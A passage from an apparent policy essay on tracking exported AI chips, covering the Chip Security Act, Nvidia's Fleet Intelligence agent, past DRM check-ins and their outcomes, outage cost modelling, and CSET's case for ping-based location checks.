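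Bargaining best explains the timing of the summons. Chen notes in *For Nvidia* that it came days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after the Trump administration lifted its block on H20 sales. By casting doubt on the chip, China could show that it did not regard the sales as a favor to be repaid. But officials kept discouraging purchases for months, which they would hardly have needed to do for one round of talks.

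China's support for domestic chips probably drove most of the policy, while the American proposals supplied a public justification. If so, the proposals did harm before Congress had passed any of them, by giving a foreign regulator a reason to question a chip that was legal to sell and that, according to Nvidia, had none of the proposed functions. Chinese companies could also turn to domestic chips, though these were less capable. A cloud company in Malaysia that has built its services on Nvidia's software has fewer alternatives.

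### What the industry says is possible

American chip makers argued against the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some way of detecting diverted chips, on the grounds that it could hurt foreign sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association's president, John Neuffer, wrote in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that rushing to legislate "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine trust in American chips around the world. Industry groups also point out that many data centers have little or no internet connection. They would like the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, to test tracking methods before Congress requires any.

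Neuffer objected to "on-chip mechanisms", a term that fits location pings better than the other ways of complying that the June 2026 text allows, since an auditor who counts servers needs no new circuits. The objection that the mechanisms are untested is also weaker now that Nvidia's own tracking software is in use.

Foster's account of what Nvidia told him in private is more specific than anything the company has published. According to Newsroom America, he said Nvidia's representatives responded to the measures in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has a stake in the matter as a cosponsor of the bill, but Nvidia's later decision to require location checks from some customers makes his account more plausible.

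"We can do this" and "potentially infeasible" may also refer to different things. Nvidia could probably collect signed replies from chips whose owners cooperate. Getting reliable answers from an owner trying to deceive it is much harder, and stopping an unlicensed chip from working is harder still. Reuters noted in 2025 that Foster's second aim, preventing unlicensed chips from starting, would be technically more complex than checking their location. Foster still has that aim, and told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring a license to operate advanced chips and a check of that license before a chip could connect. That would be a disabling check, much closer to DRM than the Chip Security Act is.

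### Security and trust

Nvidia's main technical argument is that any remote control built for the government is also available to an attacker who finds it. In August 2025 it said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Security specialists made a similar case in the 1990s against the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government promoted and whose keys officials would keep. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the part that gave officials access and still use the encryption. The project ended soon afterward.

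The argument is strongest against a kill switch. A chip that obeys a shutdown command has to accept commands from outside, so anyone who can forge one can stop the chip. A location check only needs the chip to sign a random number and send it back. Someone who broke that system might learn where chips were or fake their replies. That would be embarrassing and would help smugglers, but it could not shut down a data center. Nvidia's word "secret" also matters, because Congress would be requiring a publicly known function that outside specialists could examine.

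Supporters do not claim that location checks would catch every smuggler. A March 2026 letter published by the office of Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who sponsors the Senate version of the bill, concedes that "no tool is foolproof". According to the 2025 Reuters report, the case for the checks was that they would separate chips that very probably had not been smuggled from those that deserved investigation.

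The objection about trust is harder to answer with engineering. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify chips' locations, but argues that a government mandate would suggest growing American control over the technology. A foreign buyer might therefore accept a location check that Nvidia chose to make but resent the same check if Washington required it.

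*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also warned that a badly designed law could erode trust in American chips, although it credited the draft it examined with ruling out features that disabled chips without due process. The June 2026 text gives foreign customers no such assurance, because it neither requires nor forbids a kill switch.

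Six firms that track international shipments of sensitive technology, however, wrote in support of the bill, arguing that it would make American chip companies more competitive, according to an NBC News report reposted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. These firms would presumably gain business from the bill, while the chip makers would bear some of the cost.

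### What Fleet Intelligence sends

Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, began as a way to keep data centers running. In December 2025 Nvidia presented it as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and stated that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. (The license check in its virtual GPU software is separate.)

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. As Nvidia described it when the service became generally available in May 2026, the agent collects data about the machine, including power use, temperature, how busy the processors are, hardware errors, and driver and firmware versions. It sends this data to Nvidia's cloud service, which shows it to the customer on a dashboard. The agent can read settings but cannot change them. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and a customer can save a sample of the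 output locally to see exactly what the agent would send.

The service can also carry out attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and what software it runs. The agent asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and configuration, and the chip signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. The check runs once a day or whenever the customer asks.

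Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on only two generations of chip, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. It can monitor the older Hopper chips but cannot get this signed proof from them. The Hopper chips include the H20, which worried China's regulator, and the H100, which many data centers still use.

A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running firmware that Nvidia recognizes, but not where the chip is. Nvidia's May 2026 description does not explain how the service would verify a location, although its dashboard groups servers by the site or cloud zone in which the customer enrolled them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) states that the tool uses data from servers and the delay in their messages, which would resemble the ping method, but Nvidia's announcements do not confirm this. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification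 for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to tell most countries apart, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, which is across a narrow strait.

The missing detail determines how easily a smuggler could cheat. Suppose a company moved a rack of Blackwell chips from Malaysia to Shenzhen and relayed their reports through a computer in Malaysia. The chips would still pass attestation, because they are genuine. If Nvidia judged location from the internet address, the rack would appear to be in Malaysia. If a server near Kuala Lumpur timed a signed reply from each chip, the delay would reveal the extra distance, since Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away and a round trip through fiber takes at least 25 milliseconds.

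Reports from Hopper chips are easier to fake because they carry no proof from the chip itself. An owner could presumably alter the published agent to report chips that had left the building as still there. Publishing the code helps customers confirm that the agent does not spy on them, but it also makes the agent easier to alter. For these older chips, counts by visiting inspectors are probably still the better check.

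### From optional to required

Nvidia tightened the terms in less than a year. The table shows what a cloud company gave up at each stage by declining to use Fleet Intelligence.

| Date | Status of Fleet Intelligence | Cost of declining |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Optional | None |
| May 2026 | Generally available and free | None |
| Early November 2026 | Reported condition for becoming an official Nvidia partner in Southeast Asia | Partner status |
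| November 30, 2026 | To be required of all neoclouds outside the United States | Not stated |

Bloomberg reported the change in Southeast Asia, and the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* summarizes its report. Nvidia did not comment immediately. The Commerce Department then issued a rule on November 16 that covers remote access to chips and requires a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

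By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US officials were investigating over chips diverted to China. The board reinstated him on November 23, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Congress had called him to answer questions in the first week of December.

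The announcement came the day before the first of those sessions. Nvidia called Fleet Intelligence a secure tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" (BIS is part of the Commerce Department). The company also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the program departed from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

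Huang's position had also changed. In May 2025 he told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On December 3, 2026, he told senators that he believed smuggling was happening, and that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to "help detect and prevent" it. The agent can help detect smuggling, but it can prevent it only by deterring smugglers.

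Nvidia therefore chose a reporting check before any law required one. The company may hope that its own tool will satisfy the Commerce Department if the Chip Security Act passes. It may also have wanted something to show Congress. The timing supports the second reason, but both may be true.

### What Nvidia has not said

The announcement uses the future tense and, as Voltgrid News notes, gives no start date. A neocloud cannot tell from it whether the rule applies to chips it already owns or only to new orders. Nvidia also does not define "neocloud", so it is unclear whether a foreign telephone company that rents out a few hundred chips would count. The large American cloud companies are presumably exempt, even for their data centers abroad.

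It is also unclear how the rule applies to Chinese companies. Its wording covers neoclouds outside the United States without distinguishing between countries, so it seems to include a Chinese company that bought Nvidia chips legally. If Nvidia enforced the rule in China, Chinese buyers would have to report to an American company on chips inside their own country, which is close to the tracking their regulator objected to in 2025. But the buyers would install the software themselves and could read its code.

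The announcement also sets no penalty for chips that stop reporting. Nvidia would need to decide how long a chip may go without reporting before someone asks about it, and what happens if the owner has no good answer. Honest data centers will often miss reports. If 1% of the 100,000 or so processors that Fleet Intelligence now covers were off for repairs or cut off by a network fault on a given day, Nvidia would have 1,000 missing reports to explain. A grace period of a week or two would remove most of these. Nvidia sells millions of data-center processors a year, so the number of missing reports would grow quickly if the requirement spread.

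Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed gives some idea of what it might do. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. According to Mollman, Huang said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment. Nvidia had no way to switch off the chips Megaspeed already had. Refusing further sales would work well against a neocloud that needs new chips every year, but a front company set up to make one large purchase would lose nothing.

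It is also unclear who will see the data. The phrase "for BIS audits" suggests that customers would show their records to officials on request, but Nvidia's service stores the information too. A customer that rents chips to banks or ministries may want to know whether a US agency could demand the data from Nvidia without telling the customer. The reports contain no customer files, but a record of how busy every server is could reveal when a client was training a large model.

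### How customers have responded

Little evidence has appeared in the days since the announcement. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has its Asian hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new US rules "another hurdle" and worried that they would end up "vilifying an entire region", because customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements. But he did not object to the software. If promising to install it would help customers get approval for chips, he said, "then, by all means, we're going to do it."

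Rudometkin complained about delay and thought the tracking tool might shorten it. This suggests a bargain that game publishers could rarely offer, in which buyers who accept a check get the product sooner. But Rudometkin is only one seller, and his company would not bear most of the burden. The neoclouds that must run the agent might feel differently about sending daily reports to their supplier.

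Some companies had accepted the service before it became compulsory. Nvidia developed it with two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, and Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, praised its early warnings of failing hardware. The praise appears in Nvidia's own publicity, but the benefit is plausible, because one faulty processor can hold up a training job that uses thousands. Companies that install the agent for that reason have a motive to keep it running, but smugglers don't. The volunteers' experience is weak evidence of how many of the companies that now have to use it will report honestly.

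## What the cases share and where AI chips differ

Nvidia's tracking rule is the newest in a series of check-ins that goes back to 2008. The table lists the main ones by date. A dash means there is no clear figure or none applies.

| Product | Buyer | Interval | Type | Longest outage | Time to crack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware ESX, 2008 | Data centers | One forgotten date | Disabling | Up to 1.5 days | — | VMware removed the code |
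| Ubisoft games, 2010 | Players | Continuous | Disabling | About 2 days | About 6 weeks | Ubisoft relaxed it from 2011 |
| Capcom's PlayStation downloads, 2011 | Players | Every launch | Disabling | About 3 weeks | — | Sony gave users free games |
| Diablo III, 2012 | Players | Continuous | Disabling | About a day, then on and off | — | Blizzard kept it |
| SimCity, 2013 | Players | Continuous | Disabling | Several days | Days | Offline mode a year later |
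| Xbox One, 2013 | Players | 24 hours | Disabling | Never in force | — | Microsoft withdrew it |
| Adobe Creative Cloud, 2013 | Designers | About 30 days | Disabling | About 27 hours | 1 day | Adobe kept it |
| Synopsys and Cadence reports | Chip designers | During use | Reporting | — | Offline copies never report | Lawsuits, one $18 million settlement |
| Nvidia virtual GPU | Data centers | About a day | Disabling, in steps | — | Imitation servers exist | Nvidia kept it |
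| Cisco vEdge, 2023 | Companies | One expired certificate | Disabling | About 2 days | — | Cisco issued new software |
| VMware Cloud Foundation 9, 2025 | Data centers | 180 days | Reporting, then disabling | — | — | Broadcom kept it |
| PlayStation downloads, 2026 | Players | Once | Disabling | — | — | Sony kept it |
| 2K games, 2026 | Players | 14 days | Disabling | — | Disputed | 2K left Denuvo out of its next basketball game |
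| Fleet Intelligence, 2026 | Neoclouds | Daily | Reporting | — | — | Nvidia is making it compulsory |

Reporters wrote about most of these checks because something had gone wrong. License checks that work for years rarely make the news, so the table can't show how often check-ins fail. It is more useful for comparing the cases.

### Which checks lasted

In nine of these cases, a company deliberately imposed a check that could disable its product, then either kept the check or dropped it. VMware's date and Cisco's certificate disabled products by accident, two of the systems only report and don't disable anything, and the Capcom case was more about a single outage than a dispute over the rule.

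If customers cared mainly about how often a product had to connect, we would expect sellers to have dropped the frequent checks and kept the others. To some extent they did, giving up three of the five checks that ran at least daily (Ubisoft's, SimCity's and Microsoft's) but only one of the four that ran less often (2K's). However, Blizzard repeated Diablo III's check, one of the strictest, in the next game, and Nvidia still uses short leases in data centers.

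Whether customers could go elsewhere predicts the outcome slightly better than the interval does. Microsoft's customers could order a PlayStation and Ubisoft's could buy other publishers' games, and both companies backed down. In the other seven cases customers had no close substitute or would have paid heavily to switch, and all but two of those checks, SimCity's and 2K's, survived. This explanation therefore gets two of the nine cases wrong, while the interval gets three wrong. But nobody else sold Assassin's Creed II, and if Ubisoft's players count as captive too, the two explanations tie. Knowing that a company retreated also makes it easy to call its product replaceable.

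The speed of the retreats is better evidence that substitutes mattered. Microsoft retreated in 13 days, and VMware dropped its expiry dates within about a month. Each faced a rival offering a similar product at the time. Ubisoft and SimCity's publisher had no such rival and took about a year.

Customers who learn about a check before they pay can refuse to buy, but this seems to matter only when they have a substitute. Diablo III's buyers knew about the check beforehand, and millions bought the game anyway. Microsoft's customers had not yet paid either, but they could buy a competing console instead.

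Explaining a check in detail was not enough to keep it in place. Microsoft published detailed terms and had to withdraw them, while Sony explained very little in 2026 and kept its rule. Sony's lack of explanation did confuse its customers, and the Chip Security Act could cause similar confusion abroad. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that attaching the act to the annual defense bill is inhibiting debate, so many foreign buyers may not hear of its terms until they are law.

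### Who could refuse a chip with a check

The largest cloud companies have the best alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so they could move some work to those if a check became a nuisance. They also have the least reason to complain so far, because Nvidia's rule covers only neoclouds outside the United States and the Chip Security Act would exempt chips inside the country.

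Neoclouds are in a much weaker position. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia now wants each neocloud's customer list, with every customer's capacity needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. Demand still exceeds supply, so Nvidia's allocation determines which neoclouds grow. Nvidia declined to comment on the report. Neoclouds that will hand over their customer lists to get chips will probably install a tracking program too.

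A neocloud could avoid Nvidia's own rule by buying from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Buying from AMD would not avoid the Chip Security Act, which would apply to advanced AI chips exported by any American designer. A legal requirement therefore removes the kind of competitor that defeated Microsoft in 2013, one selling a similar product without the check.

That leaves Chinese chips, whose supply the United States is also trying to limit. CSIS repeats the allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced semiconductors. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) writes that the export rule of November 16, 2026 restored restrictions meant to stop such orders. McGuire also expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to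 China of the most advanced chipmaking machines it can still buy from the Dutch company ASML. China's own toolmakers are gaining market share, but CSET found that lithography, the step in which ASML's machines print circuits onto silicon, remains one of their weakest areas. So a foreign buyer who dislikes American checks will probably find few Chinese chips to buy for some years.

Governments can refuse chips even when their companies would accept them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Beijing can approve imports selectively or make companies buy domestic chips as a condition of approval. Beijing has already held back chips that Chinese companies wanted. Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for general approval from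 Beijing. Several large Chinese internet companies had meanwhile obtained about 10,000 each.

Game publishers only had to satisfy players, but a chip maker may persuade a Chinese cloud company to accept a check and still lose the sale because the Chinese government objects. A government in Southeast Asia, on the other hand, might welcome a check that brought its companies faster export licenses.

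### How many chips an outage would stop

A license server outage locks a chip only if it lasts longer than the time left on the chip's token. Suppose each token lasts for a time T and the chip renews it halfway through. A working chip then always has between T/2 and T left on its token. If chips renew at different times, the time left is spread evenly over that range.

Suppose also that outages last m on average and follow an exponential distribution, a common model in which short outages are frequent and long ones rare. In this model the chance that an outage lasts longer than a time r is e^(−r/m). Averaging that chance over every remaining time from T/2 to T gives:

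average share of chips locked per outage = (2m/T) × (e^(−T/2m) − e^(−T/m))

If outages last 6 hours on average and tokens last 24 hours, the result is 0.5 × (0.135 − 0.018), or about 6%. With 14-day tokens, it is far below one in a billion.

The 6% is an average over outages of very different lengths. About 86% of outages end within 12 hours and lock no chips, while about 2% last more than a day and lock all of them. A large training job is more likely to be interrupted than the average implies, because it may need all its chips at once. If the chips' tokens expired at different times, the job would stop when the first one expired, which would happen in about 14% of outages. The operator could reduce this to 6% by renewing all the tokens at the same moment.

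The more serious problem is the exponential model itself, under which an outage that has already lasted a day has the same expected time remaining as one that has just begun. That may be roughly true of a crashed server, but not of a break-in, after which the operator keeps the system offline on purpose. With a mean of 6 hours, the model puts the chance of a three-week outage like Sony's in 2011 below one in a trillion trillion trillion.

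The next table shows how an outage of exactly three weeks would affect a cluster of 10,000 chips that stayed switched on. Rental prices vary with the chip model and the length of the contract, so the cost estimate assumes a round $3 per chip per hour, or $720,000 a day for the cluster.

| Token length | Share locked, ordinary outages | Share locked, three-week outage | Average time lost per chip, three-week outage | Lost rent |
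|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6% | All | 20 days | $14.6 million |
| 48 hours | 0.4% | All | 19.5 days | $14 million |
| 14 days | Almost none | All | 10.5 days | $7.6 million |
| 30 days | Almost none | 40% | 1.2 days | $0.9 million |
| 42 days | Almost none | None | None | None |

An ordinary outage would cost this cluster much less, about $10,500 on average with 24-hour tokens, and most would cost nothing. But if one outage in a hundred were like Sony's, that one would cause more than 90% of all the lost computing time. An authority that judged its system by a few years without such an outage would badly underestimate the risk.

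A chip won't lock during an outage if its token lasts at least twice as long as the outage. Tokens would have to last six weeks to keep every chip running through a three-week outage. A smuggler could then keep running chips for up to six weeks after renewals stopped. The authority can't give the extra time only to honest operators unless it already knows who the smugglers are.

### Alarms in place of lockouts

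With a reporting check, the operator knows when its own server was down and can disregard reports missed then. A chip with a disabling check cannot distinguish a broken server from a refused license, so it stops working in both cases.

Most of the remaining false alarms would come from customers' own networks and repairs. If smugglers had taken 1% of a million exported chips and stopped them from reporting, and 2% of the legitimately held chips were also not reporting at any given time, investigators would face 10,000 real alarms and 19,800 false ones. About two in three alarms would be false. Along with a grace period, grouping the alarms would help, because a data center that loses its connection is one case to investigate, however many chips it holds.

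Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that false alarms burden responsible companies and hardly disturb smugglers. Ubisoft's check had the same fault once a crack was available. But a false alarm only takes up some staff time, while a false lockout would cost the 10,000-chip cluster $30,000 an hour.

Hoefer, a government relations strategist, would prefer stricter vetting of buyers and resellers. Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, shows how vetting can fail. McGuire, citing The New York Times, writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore company. It had no customers and no experience running a data center, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Suppliers could ship to it without a license because it was a Singapore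 company on paper. A check on the chip itself does not depend on the buyer's documents.

Hoefer also objects that location records would show enemies where important computers are. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that Nvidia already collects much more revealing data about customers' chips, and that location software would not show what anyone computes. The reply is fair for customers that already send Nvidia such data, but it does little to answer the objection for those that send nothing today.

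### What one crack is worth

People who crack games mostly give their work away, and each download saves someone the price of a game. Smuggled chips are worth far more. Juniewicz, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap isn't proof of smuggling, since two countries may record the same shipment differently, but it also covers only one route. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in the same two years. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth more than $13.5 billion.

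A smuggler could hire a laboratory with a small part of that income. A government that wanted the computing power for its army could attack the chips regardless of the income. Game companies rarely faced either kind of attacker.

A crack for an AI chip might spread as a download, as with PC games, or have to be repeated on each device, as with the Xbox One. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Petrie, the former Intel firmware engineer who designed the chip licenses described earlier, says that adding ping-based checks to Nvidia's chips would not be much work, because the communication hardware is already there and Nvidia would only need to update the firmware. However, every chip of one model would run the same firmware, so a tool that exploited a flaw in it could circulate as a file. A check built into the circuits, like the one in Petrie's license design,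 would probably force an attacker to work on each chip separately.

A thief who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location replies. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing a chip by its hardware fingerprint, the small physical differences between chips of the same model, so that there would be no key to steal. Their method recognized up to 100% of chips in small tests, but even rare mistakes would matter on a large scale. If one in 10,000 chips could pass for a given missing chip, a smuggler with 10,000 chips could expect to have one that did.

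A chip that switches itself off outside an approved area has a further weakness, because its owner may be able to mislead it about where it is. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* explains that a chip might estimate its location from how quickly well-known servers answer, but in a private data center the owner controls the network and can set up fake servers that answer at once. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus says the servers would have to prove their identity to the chip. The same article describes a method from the University of Florida's Mark Tehranipoor, in which neighboring machines keep checking that they are still near each other. Stealing one server from a rack would set off an alarm, but shipping the entire group together would not.

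### CSET's assessment of location checks

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined the reporting approach in detail in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, judging each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they had looked at inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four standards. Every other method, including satellite positioning and inferring a chip's location from the networks around it, fell short on security.

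The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, so the result does not depend on one favorable assumption. But nobody has run either method on millions of chips, so the researchers had to assume how often smugglers would cheat successfully. CSET recommends using pings for routine checks and sending inspectors to follow up on suspicious cases.

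CSET calls the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had estimated that a software-only system, without inspectors, would cost less than $1 million over several years. The landmark servers alone could cost more than that. AI Frontiers cites research showing that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. If each cost $20,000 a year to rent, secure and maintain, 500 would cost $10 million a year. That is nearly as much as the $12 million that the Congressional Budget Office expects the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, to need for the Chip Security Act through 2031. The $10 million is still very little compared with the value of the smuggled chips.

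CSET proposes letting companies choose their own methods at first, after which BIS could require the ones that worked best. CSET also proposes making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. To avoid conflicts of interest, an independent company certified by BIS would run the landmark servers.

AI chips differ from every game and program in the table because the seller has a conflict of interest. A publisher wants its license check to work because it believes piracy reduces its sales. A chip maker has already been paid for a chip that ends up with a smuggler, and a strict check might cost it the next order. Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence itself and sells to the companies it checks. The company does have reasons to take smuggling seriously, including investigations and the threat of a sales ban. But McGuire draws a similar lesson from the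 Megaspeed affair and warns against leaving enforcement to private companies.

CSET's researchers support location checks with reservations. They believe the checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but they think policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' weaknesses. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

Location checks also miss remote use, which IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats as a separate thing to verify. McGuire writes that the Chinese company Alibaba committed to being Megaspeed's main customer. Chips that served Alibaba without leaving Megaspeed's data centers would have passed every location check.

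### Chips that never answer

A chip can train AI models while disconnected from the internet, so a smuggler does not need to fake its location. A registry would flag the missed check-ins, but the chip's last declared owner might be a company set up for one purchase.

The regulator could punish an owner whose chips stop checking in by barring sellers from supplying it with more. But McGuire writes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia stopped selling to it. The ban would have to cover every reseller, and they would all need to know about it.

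A chip can also miss a check-in for innocent reasons. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could not answer a ping while they sat in boxes, and their owners may have done nothing wrong, but a registry would list them the same way as 600,000 chips running in a secret data center. The CAIS Action Fund points out that the Chip Security Act allows periodic on-site audits for data centers that keep their machines offline, and inspectors could check stored chips the same way.

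An inspector would need to open only a sample of the boxes. If 1% of the boxes in a warehouse were empty, opening 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one empty box. The inspector would first need permission to enter, which in Hong Kong would depend on the local authorities.
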